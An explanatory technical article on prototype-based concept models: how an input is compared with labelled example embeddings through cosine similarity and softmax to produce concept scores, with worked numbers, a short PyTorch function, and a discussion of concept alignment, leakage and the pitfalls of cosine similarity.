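# Prototype-based concept models: deciding whether a concept is active by comparison with labelled examples

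## Concepts, embeddings and reference examples

A prototype-based concept model is a neural network that determines whether an input has a property people can name, such as "round", by comparing the input with stored examples, called prototypes. Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, illustrates this with an apple and a ball labelled "round" and a fridge and a book labelled "not round". The model measures how similar a new object is to each of these four. An orange should be more similar to the apple and the ball and so get a score for "round" near 1, while a cereal box should be more similar to the fridge and the book and get a score near 0.

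Here "round" is a concept, a property that people can name and that the model predicts as an intermediate step towards another answer. Concepts can be visual attributes ("grey hair"), clinical findings ("bone spur") or the presence of an object ("bowl"). They are usually binary, so each training image has a 1 or a 0 for each concept. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero and Espinosa Zarlenga) defines a concept more formally as a set of examples together with a set of sentences. The examples are all the things that every sentence is true of, and the sentences are all those that are true of every example. This helps explain why the choice of examples matters. If the only examples are an apple and a ball, labelled "round", and a fridge, labelled "not round", the labels fit "small enough to hold in one hand" just as well as "round". A book labelled "not round" rules out the first meaning,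 because it also fits in one hand.

The model first passes each picture through an encoder, a neural network that turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding. It compares embeddings rather than pixels because two pictures of the same ball in different light can differ at almost every pixel. Training should produce similar embeddings for inputs that share the relevant properties, though the individual numbers usually have no meaning that a person could state. In a toy version with two numbers, the apple might be at (0.9, 0.2), the ball at (0.8, 0.1), the fridge at (0.1, 0.9) and the book at (0.2, 0.8). An orange at (0.85, 0.2) would then be close to the apple and the ball. Real embeddings often have hundreds of numbers. The same encoder can process the new input and the stored examples, which makes their embeddings directly comparable. The model then averages the examples' labels,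 giving more weight to the more similar examples.

### The concept bottleneck

The comparison with prototypes is one component of a larger design, the concept bottleneck model. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) studied this design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, using knee x-rays and photographs of birds. An ordinary network predicts the severity grade of osteoarthritis directly from the x-ray's pixels. A concept bottleneck model first predicts ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and then computes the grade from those ten numbers alone, which form the "bottleneck". If a radiologist realises that a supposed bone spur is an artefact in the image, they can overwrite that number, which is called an intervention, and the model recomputes the grade.

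Barbiero divides these models into three parts. A backbone (the encoder) maps the input to an embedding, a second component turns the embedding into concepts, and a third turns the concepts into the final prediction. In the usual concept bottleneck, the second component multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight for each concept, adds up the results and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. A prototype-based model replaces this component and can leave the other two as they are. To decide whether an input is "round", it compares the input with labelled examples, such as an apple, a ball, a fridge and a book, instead of using a few hundred weights that people can't interpret.

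### Why a concept's name may not match what the model detects

In the usual version, the output named "round" need not respond to roundness, because training pushes it to match the labels, and other features may match them too. Concept alignment is agreement between what the model's concept responds to and what a person means by its name. Koh and colleagues estimated it by concept accuracy, the share of concept labels that the model predicts correctly on images held back from training. Their bird models got about 97% of the labels right. In a footnote, they warned that a model that has learned spurious correlations can also score well if the held-back images are skewed, a point that much of the later criticism develops.

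A model cannot use labels to learn the difference between two concepts that always occur together in a dataset. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2024) gives the example of a dataset with cherries but no strawberries, where every red fruit is also a circular fruit.

The same confusion can arise with the standard bird dataset. It has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and Koh and colleagues used 112 attributes, such as wing colour, as concepts. The attribute labels were noisy, so they gave every bird the majority label for its species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, for example, every crow gets the label "black wings". A network that recognised crows by their beaks could match those labels perfectly without using the wing at all.

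Raman and colleagues tested for this behaviour by blacking out parts of the bird photographs. Hiding the part that a concept refers to changed the concept prediction by an average of 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, while hiding an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. The model still predicted the colour of a bird's tail when the tail was covered, which they attributed to its using the colour of the body or head. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, had earlier reached a similar conclusion with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output. Their maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg. They cautioned that saliency methods may be ill-suited to this kind of model, so the masking experiment is the stronger evidence.

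A different problem, known as leakage, arises when developers train the concept step and the final step together. Training then adjusts the concept predictions partly to improve the final answer, so they can absorb information about that answer that is unrelated to the concept. Margeloiu and colleagues showed this with x-ray models that had one concept each. A predictor given the concept's true value graded severity with an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models worked from the x-ray instead, and their errors were between 0.44 and 0.50. It is hard to see how they could do better than a predictor given the true value unless their concept predictions also contained other information.

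The severity of leakage depends on how strongly training enforces the concept labels. In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) varied that strength on synthetic images of coloured shapes. At full strength, the detected concepts agreed with the true ones 98.5% of the time. At a hundredth of that strength, agreement fell to 51.6%, roughly chance level, but accuracy on the final task stayed at 99.6%, so checking only the final answers would not have revealed the problem.

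The same study's results on the bird photographs, with full supervision, are more reassuring. Agreement with the concept labels was 95.7%, and pairing one model's concept detector with another's final step lowered species accuracy by about half a percentage point. This is good evidence against leakage in that setting, but it doesn't show whether the detector for tail colour uses the tail. Two detectors that both relied on head colour could agree with each other and with the labels, and they would also pass the exchange test.

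*Probing the Probes* reports the same gap between accuracy and alignment outside bottleneck models.

The classifiers in that 2025 paper are concept probes, which researchers fit to the internal activations of an existing network. They often classify accurately while relying heavily on features that help predict the concept but are not necessary for it.

A more hopeful reading is that the datasets are largely to blame. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) reports that concept bottleneck models learn to use the right parts of an image when the link between image features and concepts is clear, for instance because the concepts do not always occur together. Some of Raman and colleagues' own results support this. On synthetic images in which the shapes at different positions varied independently, hiding the relevant shape moved the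 prediction by 0.5, compared with only about 0.05 for hiding another shape. These models were still not robust, since the researchers could move the concept predictions of the same kind of model across the full range from 0 to 1 by searching for the most damaging changes to pixels outside the relevant shape.

### What stored examples are meant to add

In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026), Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues mainly object that users of an ordinary concept bottleneck model cannot check its alignment. An output named "has stripes" may depend on a background texture, and a saliency map explains only one prediction at a time. If the score comes from a comparison with a fixed set of prototypes, a person can inspect the whole set, with each picture beside its labels. Anyone who sees a fridge labelled "round" can correct the mistake by changing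 the label or removing the picture. They can also spot gaps in the set. For example, if every round prototype is red, the model may fail to recognise a green apple as round.

This check covers the examples and their labels, but not the comparison itself, because a person looks at the pictures while the model compares their embeddings. The pictures don't show which features make an input's embedding close to a prototype's. If the encoder registered mostly colour, for example, it would place a red book close to a red apple, and the book would score high for "round" even though all four prototypes had correct labels.

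### Three meanings of "prototype"

In Barbiero's illustration, a prototype is a single labelled example, the embedding of one particular apple. A person can look at the photograph of that apple, and an annotator provides its label.

Other models use the average of several examples. In the toy embedding above, the average of the apple and the ball is (0.85, 0.15), and a model could store that point to represent round things. Averaging evens out the peculiarities of individual examples and reduces the number of comparisons. But the average may not be the embedding of any photograph, so a person can inspect only the examples that went into it or the real example nearest to it. An average can also be a poor summary when a concept takes very different forms. If the encoder places a pea and a lorry wheel far apart, the point halfway between them may be close to neither.

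A prototype can also be a learned vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the rest of the network. It need not match any example, so researchers have to link it to an image to display it. Colamonaco and colleagues use a decoder, a network that turns each learned vector into a picture, and halfway through training they replace each prototype with the closest real image part from the training set. Another network, trained on human concept labels, computes the labels for their prototypes, whereas Barbiero describes prototypes with ground-truth labels.

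### Concept labels and class labels

Prototypes can also represent classes rather than concepts. In ProtoPNet, an image classifier that Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, each prototype belongs to a class, such as a species of bird. The network compares parts of a new photograph with its prototypes and can support its choice of species by displaying a similar part of a training photograph. The viewer sees that the two patches match but has to guess what they have in common, which might be a colour, a feather pattern or a bit of background. Colamonaco and colleagues criticise part-prototype networks in general on these grounds, arguing that without concept labels, the prototypes may capture recurring image patterns that a person would have no name for.

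A concept-labelled prototype has one label for each concept. An apple might be labelled 1 for "round", 1 for "edible" and 0 for "metal", so it counts in favour of "round" and against "metal". The model then predicts the final class from the concepts. A user can correct the model's output for "round", whereas ProtoPNet has no such output. Barbiero lists both designs under prototype-based concept maps, and they compare embeddings in a similar way, but his account of prototypes with ground-truth concept labels does not fit ProtoPNet.

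Classification by comparison is much older than either design. Nearest-neighbour classification, which dates from the 1950s, gives a new item the label of the closest stored example. Research on few-shot learning, which means recognising a class from a handful of examples, combined such comparisons with learned encoders. Matching Networks (2016) compared a new image with individual labelled examples, and Prototypical Networks (2017) compared it with the average of each class. ProtoPNet then applied learned prototypes to parts of images. Concept bottlenecks developed separately, with forerunners in face and animal recognition in 2009. By 2024 several groups were combining prototypes with concepts. The model that Colamonaco and colleagues published in 2026 gives each prototype both a picture and labels from a predefined list of concepts.

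## How the comparison produces a concept score

A prototype-based model first uses an encoder to turn the input into an embedding z with d numbers. It also stores m prototypes, p_1 to p_m, which are embeddings with d numbers each. To calculate a concept score, the model scales the embeddings to the same length, measures the cosine similarity between z and every prototype, turns the similarities into weights, and averages the prototypes' labels using those weights.

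To scale an embedding, the model divides every number in it by the embedding's length, which is the square root of the sum of the squares. In the toy example, the orange at (0.85, 0.2) has a length of 0.873, so its scaled embedding ẑ is (0.973, 0.229). The fridge at (0.1, 0.9) becomes (0.110, 0.994). The model then computes the cosine similarity s_j as the dot product of ẑ with each scaled prototype p̂_j, multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. For the orange and the fridge, this is 0.973 × 0.110 + 0.229 × 0.994, or about 0.335. For the orange and the apple, it is above 0.999 because their embeddings point in almost the same direction.

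A softmax then turns the m similarities into m weights:

w_j = exp(β s_j) / Σ_i exp(β s_i)

The model multiplies each similarity by the sharpness β, raises the number e (about 2.718) to that power, and divides by the total for all the prototypes. Every weight is therefore positive, and the weights sum to 1. A larger β gives a larger share to the most similar prototypes. The score for concept k is the weighted average of the labels:

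c_k = Σ_j w_j π_jk

If every label is 0 or 1, the score is simply the total weight of the prototypes that have the concept.

### A worked example

Suppose a larger encoder gives an orange a cosine of 0.9 with the apple, 0.8 with the ball, 0.2 with the fridge and 0.1 with the book.

| Prototype | Cosine | Label for "round" | exp(cosine) | Weight at β = 1 | Weight at β = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
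| Apple | 0.9 | 1 | 2.460 | 0.351 | 0.7304 |
| Ball | 0.8 | 1 | 2.226 | 0.317 | 0.2687 |
| Fridge | 0.2 | 0 | 1.221 | 0.174 | 0.0007 |
| Book | 0.1 | 0 | 1.105 | 0.158 | 0.0002 |

The weights of the apple and the ball add up to a score for "round" of about 0.67 at β = 1 and 0.999 at β = 10. Each weight is that prototype's contribution to the score, so at β = 1 the apple contributes 0.351 and the ball 0.317.

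The fridge and the book together still have a third of the weight at β = 1, although neither is much like an orange, because the ratio between two prototypes' weights depends only on the difference between their similarities to the input. The apple's weight is exp(0.7β) times the fridge's, which is about 2 at β = 1 and about 1,100 at β = 10. Adding the same amount to all four cosines would leave every weight unchanged, so the score reflects which prototypes the input resembles most, even if it doesn't closely resemble any of them.

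The same four weights give the scores for other concepts. If only the apple is labelled "edible", the orange scores 0.351 for "edible" at β = 1 and 0.730 at β = 10. Colamonaco and colleagues turn each score into a yes or a no, whichever is more probable, before making the final prediction. Under that rule, the orange counts as round at both values of β, but as edible only at β = 10.

The average also has a probabilistic interpretation. In this model, w_j is the probability of selecting prototype j for the input, and π_jk is the probability that concept k is present given that prototype, so the concept score is the overall probability that the concept is present. The score still depends on the chosen β, so a score of 0.67 does not mean that two thirds of such objects are round.

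### The calculation in code

The whole calculation takes five lines in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks:

```python
import torch
from torch import einsum

def concept_scores(z, P, pi, beta):
    # z: (d,)    P: (m, d)    pi: (m, k), as decimals
    z_hat = z / z.norm()
    P_hat = P / P.norm(dim=1, keepdim=True)
    s = einsum('d,md->m', z_hat, P_hat)   # m cosines
    w = torch.softmax(beta * s, dim=0)    # m weights
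    return einsum('m,mk->k', w, pi)       # k concept scores
```

The einsum function multiplies arrays along the dimensions that share a letter and sums over any letter missing to the right of the arrow. In `'d,md->m'` the missing letter is d, so the model multiplies the d numbers of the input by those of each prototype and adds up the products, leaving one cosine per prototype. In `'m,mk->k'` it sums over the prototypes and leaves one score per concept. In the worked example, m is 4. With the three concepts "round", "edible" and "metal", the label table has four rows and three columns:

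| Prototype | Round | Edible | Metal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ball | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fridge | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Book | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 1 the function returns 0.668, 0.351 and 0.174. These scores don't have to sum to 1, because an object can have several of the properties or none.

### One set of prototypes or one set per concept

The code compares the input with a single set of prototypes and uses the resulting weights for every concept. Barbiero describes a label table with one row per prototype and one column per concept, and says each concept has p labelled prototypes (p is his letter for m). His wording fits either one shared set or a separate set of the same size for each concept. Colamonaco and colleagues, whose model he cites as an example, use a shared set.

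*GRAPE* (2026) describes a model for diagnosis from x-rays that gives each concept its own set of M prototypes of length 1. The model compares each prototype with the embedding at every position in the image and keeps that prototype's highest cosine. It does not average labels at this stage, because each prototype already belongs to one concept. A version of the present formula with a separate set for each concept would store an array of k × m × d numbers and apply a softmax to each concept's m similarities.

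Sharing a set of prototypes restricts which combinations of scores the model can produce, because the list of scores is always a blend of rows from the label table. In the table above, the only edible prototype is the apple, which is also round, so the score for "edible" can never be higher than the score for "round". A banana is edible but not round, and no encoder could give it a high score for "edible" and a low score for "round". Adding a banana to the prototypes would make this possible.

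A related problem arises when two properties appear in separate prototypes but never together. Suppose the only two prototypes are a green apple, labelled round but not red, and a red book, labelled red but not round. A red ball equally similar to both gets 0.5 for "round" and 0.5 for "red". The two scores can't both be near 1, because their sum can't exceed the largest number of these properties found in any single prototype, which here is one.

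The model in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) has one prototype for every combination of shape and colour. There are three shapes and three colours, so there are nine prototypes, and one softmax divides the weight among them. To get the score for a colour, the model adds the weights of the three prototypes with that colour. This is the same as taking a weighted average of labels from a table with nine rows and six columns, where each prototype's row has a 1 for its shape and a 1 for its colour. The weights come from squared distances instead of cosines.

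The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of properties. Objects in CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-generated scenes, have one of three shapes, eight colours, two sizes and two materials, which makes 96 combinations. Colamonaco and colleagues got their best result on this dataset with 100 prototypes. The two numbers may be close by coincidence, but a shared set does need about that many prototypes to cover every combination exactly.

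Sharing can also be useful because, as Colamonaco and colleagues point out, correcting one concept can improve the others. If a person marks the orange as edible, the model can set the weight of every inedible prototype to zero. Only the apple remains, so the score for "round" rises to 1 as well. They also warn that the same link can spoil a correct score. Marking a banana as edible would raise its score for "round" to 1, although a banana isn't round.

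### Matching Networks, kernel regression and attention

The formula itself is about ten years old. Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, used it to recognise a class from as little as one labelled example. Their prediction for a new input x̂ is

ŷ = Σ_i a(x̂, x_i) y_i

where the x_i are labelled examples, the y_i are their class labels, and a is a softmax over cosine similarities. They do not multiply the cosines by a sharpness factor, so β is 1. Each y_i is a list with a 1 for the example's class and a 0 for every other class. If the apple, ball, fridge and book belonged to the classes "fruit", "toy", "appliance" and "stationery", the orange would get the scores 0.351, 0.317, 0.174 and 0.158, and the prediction would be "fruit". Replacing each class label with a row of concept labels turns this into the concept formula. The only difference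 in the result is that the class scores must sum to 1, while the concept scores need not.

Vinyals and colleagues emphasise that the network can recognise new classes from a new set of labelled examples, without changing its parameters. Someone could similarly add the concept "metal" to a trained prototype-based concept model by adding a column to the label table. The scores for "metal" would be useful only if the encoder already placed metal objects near one another, which training on other concepts does not guarantee.

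They also describe a more elaborate version, in which each example's embedding depends on all the other examples. It still ends with the same weighted average, but it would make a concept model harder to inspect, because adding one picture could change the embeddings of all the others.

*ProtoQuant* (2026) uses almost the same softmax to classify images. It computes the cosine between the embedding at each position in an image and each vector in a learned list, multiplies the cosines by a factor α, and turns the results into weights. Each vector counts as its own concept, and the concept's score is the highest weight its vector gets anywhere in the image. The model therefore needs no label table. A label table lets several prototypes count towards "round" and one prototype count towards several concepts.

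The name for the multiplier varies between papers. *ProtoQuant* calls its multiplier, α, a "temperature", although a temperature usually divides the similarities. Colamonaco and colleagues report a "temperature of 25" for the bird photographs, the only dataset on which they use cosines. This is almost certainly a multiplier, equivalent to β = 25, because dividing by 25 would have given no prototype more than 1.08 times the weight of another, and every bird would have received almost the same concept scores.

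The formula is a form of kernel regression, which predicts a value for a new point by averaging the known values at other points, with more weight for nearer ones. The kernel is the function that determines how the weight falls off with distance. Nadaraya and Watson each proposed this form of weighted average in 1964, and Vinyals and colleagues compare their own formula to a kernel density estimator. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance between two points is 2 − 2s, where s is their cosine, so exp(βs) is proportional to exp(−β × distance² / 2), a bell curve with a width of 1/√β.

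This explains the scores in the worked example geometrically. The orange is at a distance of 0.45 from the apple and 1.26 from the fridge, and no two embeddings of length 1 can be more than 2 apart. At β = 1 the bell curve has a width of 1, so the fridge still gets a substantial weight. At β = 10 the width is 0.32, so the fridge is four widths away and has almost no influence.

Nearest-neighbour classification is a special case of this average, as Vinyals and colleagues note. If the few closest examples have equal weights and the rest have zero weight, the result is the share of those neighbours with the label. The three closest neighbours of the orange are the apple, the ball and the fridge, so "round" would score 2/3.

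Attention, the operation that transformers use to combine information from different words, follows the same pattern. In Barbiero's breakdown, a transformer turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It compares one token's query with the keys of the others, applies a softmax, and uses the results as weights to average the values. In a prototype-based model, the input embedding is the query, the prototypes are the keys and their labels are the values. The last line of the code above is the same averaging step. However, transformers usually compare queries and keys by a dot product divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. Their values are also learned vectors with no stated meaning, while each number in a prototype's label refers to a named concept.

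### Comparison with a linear concept head

The usual way to turn an embedding into concept scores is with a linear concept head. For each concept, it takes the dot product of the embedding and a list of weights, then applies the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). *Psychologically Plausible Deep Learning with Differentiable Tversky Similarity* (2025) calls the lists of weights in such linear layers "concept prototypes", because a dot product measures a kind of similarity. But training adjusts these weights freely, so they don't correspond to any particular picture.

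With one positive prototype p₊ and one negative prototype p₋, a prototype-based model is itself a linear classifier. The score is the positive prototype's share of the weight:

c = exp(β s₊) / (exp(β s₊) + exp(β s₋))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(β s₊) gives

c = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(s₊ − s₋))) = σ(β ẑ · (p̂₊ − p̂₋))

Comparing an input with the two prototypes gives the same score as applying a linear head with weights β(p̂₊ − p̂₋) to its scaled embedding. In the toy embedding, the scaled apple minus the scaled fridge is (0.866, −0.777). At β = 10, the weights are therefore 8.66 and −7.77, and the orange gets a score of 0.999.

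The equivalence also holds in reverse, because any weight vector of length at most 2β equals β times the difference between two vectors of length 1. A developer could therefore rewrite a trained linear head of this kind as a comparison with two "prototypes", but these would probably not be the embeddings of any real images. The comparison makes a model easier to inspect only if the vectors come from examples that a person can look at.

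With more prototypes, the score becomes

c = σ(log Σ₊ exp(β s_j) − log Σ₋ exp(β s_j))

where Σ₊ is a sum over the positive prototypes and Σ₋ is a sum over the negative ones. When β is large, each logarithm is close to β times the highest similarity in its group, so the model roughly compares the best positive match with the best negative match. This allows it to represent concepts that a linear head on the same embedding cannot.

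For example, suppose an encoder places two round objects, a pea and a lorry wheel, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and two objects that are not round, a matchstick and a door, at (0, 1) and (0, −1). A linear head with weights a and b and a constant term t gives the round objects scores of a + t and −a + t. Both must be positive, so their sum, 2t, must be positive too. The other two objects get scores of b + t and −b + t, which must both be negative, so 2t must also be negative. No linear head can therefore classify all four objects correctly. A model that stores them as prototypes does, with scores above 0.999 for the round objects and below 0.001 for the others at β = 10.

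This advantage is smaller when the encoder and the concept head are trained together, because training can move the pea and the lorry wheel to the same side. It matters more when the encoder is fixed, or when a concept takes forms so different that the encoder keeps them apart.

The numbers of positive and negative prototypes also affect the score. If an input is equally similar to all the prototypes, its score is the share of them that have the concept, so three positive prototypes and one negative prototype would give 0.75. In a linear head, a constant term of log 3, or about 1.1, would have the same effect.

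A large group of negative prototypes can outweigh the closest match. If an input has a cosine of 0.9 with one round prototype and 0.8 with each of three prototypes that are not round, its score for "round" at β = 10 is 0.48, so the model would classify it as "not round" even though its closest match is round. Colamonaco and colleagues describe a concept such as "red" as active if and only if part of the image looks like at least one of the red prototypes. That description is accurate when a single prototype has nearly all the weight, but it does not fit this example.

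Linear heads remain in use in much larger models. Steerling-8B, from Guide Labs, has about 8 billion parameters, and Barbiero calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe inserting a concept bottleneck with more than 33,000 named concepts between its transformer and the layer that predicts words. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) gives each concept's score as σ(w_c · h + b_c), where h is the model's internal vector of 4,096 numbers, w_c is a list of weights and b_c is a constant. The same paper counts 33,732 concepts, which require about 138 million weights in total.

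Replacing this head with a shared set of prototypes would require a label table with 337 million entries for 10,000 example passages. Even then, a passage that combined concepts in a new way might not match any blend of labels the table allows. Madsen and colleagues let users trace an output back to related training data. Those examples can help a person understand what the model has learned, but the formula for a concept's score doesn't use them.

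## What cosine similarity measures and what it leaves out

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two embeddings, seen from the point where every number is zero. The cosine is 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the worked example, the orange's cosine of 0.9 with the apple corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, and its cosine of 0.2 with the fridge to about 78 degrees.

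The obvious alternative is Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between two points. The law of cosines connects the two:

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 ‖a‖ ‖b‖ cos(a, b)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a. For embeddings of length 1, this reduces to the formula used earlier for kernel regression, 2 − 2 cos(a, b), so the nearest prototype always has the highest cosine. The two measures can rank prototypes differently only when the prototypes' lengths differ. For example, the input (1, 1) has a higher cosine with the prototype (3, 3) than with (1, 0), 1 compared with 0.71, but it is closer to (1, 0), at a distance of 1 compared with 2.83.

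Cosine similarity ignores an embedding's length, which is useful if length reflects something irrelevant, such as the contrast of a photograph, but loses information if length reflects how strongly a property is present. Suppose the first number in an embedding grows with redness and the second with roundness. A faintly red, slightly round object at (0.1, 0.1) then has a cosine of 1 with a bright red ball at (0.9, 0.9), so the model cannot distinguish them. Cosine similarity is also sensitive to random error when embeddings are very short. Scaling (0.01, 0.02) to length 1 gives (0.447, 0.894) and magnifies any error in the original numbers about 45 times.

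Some evidence suggests that using length does more harm than good, at least in text. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 19 similarity measures on 19 text encoders, using seven datasets of labelled sentence pairs. It scored each measure by rank correlation, which is 1 if the measure puts the pairs in the same order as the labels and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The plain dot product, which depends on length, scored lowest, 0.082 below cosine.

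### Stretching a coordinate

Cosine similarity depends on the relative scale of an embedding's coordinates, though not on its overall length. The input (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 with both (1, 0) and (0, 1). If an encoder multiplied the first coordinate of every embedding by 3, the input would become (3, 1) and the prototypes (3, 0) and (0, 1), with cosines of 0.95 and 0.32. If only the first prototype is round, the score for "round" at β = 10 would rise from 0.5 to 0.998.

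Multiplying one coordinate of every embedding by 3 can change the cosines between embeddings, even though no information is lost, since dividing by 3 would undo it. A linear concept head could compensate by dividing its weight on that coordinate by 3, but the cosine formula has no such weight. The cosines therefore depend on the scales that training happens to give the coordinates, and are only as meaningful as those scales.

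Some common training methods do not fix those scales at all, as Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed for recommender systems. Their data is a table X with a row for each user and a column for each item, such as a film. The model learns two smaller tables, A and B. Each row of B is the embedding of an item, each row of XA is the embedding of a user, and the dot product of the two predicts whether that user will choose that item. They compared two training objectives:

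(1) minimise ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ ‖ABᵀ‖²

(2) minimise ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ (‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

In these formulas, ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in a table. The first term is the prediction error. The second term penalizes large numbers to discourage overfitting, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

In objective (1), A and B appear only as the product ABᵀ. Multiplying the first column of A by 3 and dividing the first column of B by 3 leaves the product, the predictions and the penalty unchanged, but it changes the cosines between items. For example, two items at (1, 1) and (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.71. After the division they are at (0.33, 1) and (0.33, 0), and their cosine is 0.32. If the embeddings have as many numbers as there are items, one such scaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0 without changing the recommendations.

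Objective (2) penalises the user embeddings and the item embeddings separately. Multiplying one and dividing the other changes the penalty, so training fixes their scale. The embeddings can still be rotated, but rotation leaves all angles unchanged, so the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best guide to meaning. They also cite earlier experiments in which objective (1) predicted held-out data better, so a developer who chose the more accurate model would get the arbitrary cosines.

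In simulated data on 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, three permissible scalings of a model trained with objective (1) gave very different patterns of cosine similarity between the items.

One proposed remedy is to train with cosine similarity itself. A prototype-based concept model does this when its encoder learns from the concept scores. The training error then depends on the cosines, so tripling a coordinate generally changes the error, and training favours the scale that fits the concept labels better.

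This is only a partial answer, because two encoders can fit the training labels equally well and still give different cosines for a new object. It also doesn't help if a developer adds the comparison with prototypes to a finished encoder that was trained for another purpose. However, the proof by Steck and colleagues covers only linear models. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems but did not test any.

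### A component that all embeddings share

The embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. If the encoder adds a third number that is 3 for every input, they become (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), and their cosine similarity rises to 0.9, even though the third number carries no information about how the two inputs differ.

More generally, if two embeddings of length 1 have a cosine of s and both gain an extra coordinate c, their new cosine is (s + c²) / (1 + c²). With c = 3, the gap between any two cosines shrinks to a tenth. The softmax weights depend on β times these gaps, so at β = 10 the model would behave as it did before at β = 1. Raising β to 100 would exactly undo the effect.

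That correction fails when the embeddings have different lengths. The input (1, 0) has a cosine of 1 with the prototype (4, 0) and 0 with the prototype (0, 1). If the encoder appends a third coordinate of 3 to each vector, the cosines become 0.82 and 0.90. The input now matches the second prototype better than the first, and no value of β can restore the original order.

Real encoders have shared components of this kind. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports the mean cosine between the average embeddings of different clusters. It was 0.298 for DINOv2, an image encoder, and 0.362 for a layer of Pythia-160m, a small language model. Subtracting the overall mean from the embeddings (centring) brought both figures to within 0.002 of zero.

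Centring is simple to add to a prototype-based model. The developer computes a mean over the training data once, and the model subtracts it from the input and from every prototype before scaling them to length 1. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) applies centring to CLIP, which embeds images and text in separate regions of the same space. The method therefore subtracts one mean from the image embeddings and another from the embeddings of the concept names.

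A high average cosine does not by itself show that an encoder is poor. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) compares modified CLIP image embeddings with and without part of their mean. The cosines fell into different ranges, but performance did not change significantly. This fits the formula above, because a shared component can shrink the gaps between cosines without changing their order. A concept score is more sensitive because it also depends on the size of the gaps.

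Centring can also do harm, because it makes small differences between typical inputs look large, whether or not they matter. If the mean is (1, 1), inputs at (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) have a cosine of almost exactly 1 before centring. Centring moves them to (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01), which have a cosine of 0.

### Dominant dimensions

A coordinate that varies much more than the others can also dominate the cosine, as the stretched coordinate did in the earlier example. Centring does not correct this, because it shifts the embeddings without changing their spread.

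Parupudi measured how much of an encoder's total variance lies in its most variable coordinate. In GPT-2, a language model from 2019, one of the 768 coordinates held 41% of the variance, and random pairs of sentences had an average cosine of 0.996. Suppose a concept model used such an encoder and all its prototypes had cosines between 0.99 and 1 with the input. At β = 10, no prototype could have more than 1.11 times the weight of another, so every input would get nearly the same scores.

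Nine of the 19 encoders had more than 1% of their variance in one coordinate. Cosine worked much worse on these, with an average rank correlation of 0.324, compared with 0.602 for the other ten. Removing the ten directions in which the embeddings varied most raised the average for the nine to 0.417. It lowered the correlation for the other ten by 0.014, because their leading directions contained useful information. As a check, Parupudi also removed ten random directions from the nine encoders, which had little effect.

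Another option is to keep the embeddings and change the measure. One measure he tested ranks each embedding's coordinates by size and compares the two rankings, so a huge coordinate affects the result only through its rank. It improved on cosine by 0.053 on the nine encoders and made almost no difference on the rest.

Most of the encoders trained for cosine comparison were among the ten with well-spread variance. E5-Mistral was also trained with cosine, but it had a dominant coordinate, and other measures did better than cosine on it. So training with cosine usually helps but doesn't guarantee well-spread variance. All of these results come from short texts, so an image encoder would need its own test.

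### Hubs

A hub is a point that is among the nearest neighbours of very many other points. A component shared by all the embeddings can create hubs. For example, the embeddings (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3) have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, but a prototype at (0.1, 0.1, 3) has a cosine of 0.96 with both. The prototype has little besides the shared component, so it lies close to the average direction and therefore close to many embeddings.

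In a prototype-based concept model, a hub would affect the scores of many unrelated inputs. If the ball were a hub, its label would also raise the "round" scores of lamps and boxes. An antihub is the opposite, a point that is never among any other point's nearest neighbours. It would appear beside the other prototypes, so a person inspecting them might not realise that it almost never influences a score.

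Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, looked for hubs in the embeddings of four image encoders on four datasets each. They listed every image's five nearest neighbours and counted how often each image appeared in the lists. The most frequent 1% of images appeared between 4.4 and 16.6 times as often as the average image, depending on the encoder and dataset, and between 10% and 31% of images never appeared. Without hubs, they would expect the top 1% to appear slightly more than twice as often as average and fewer than 1% of images never to appear.

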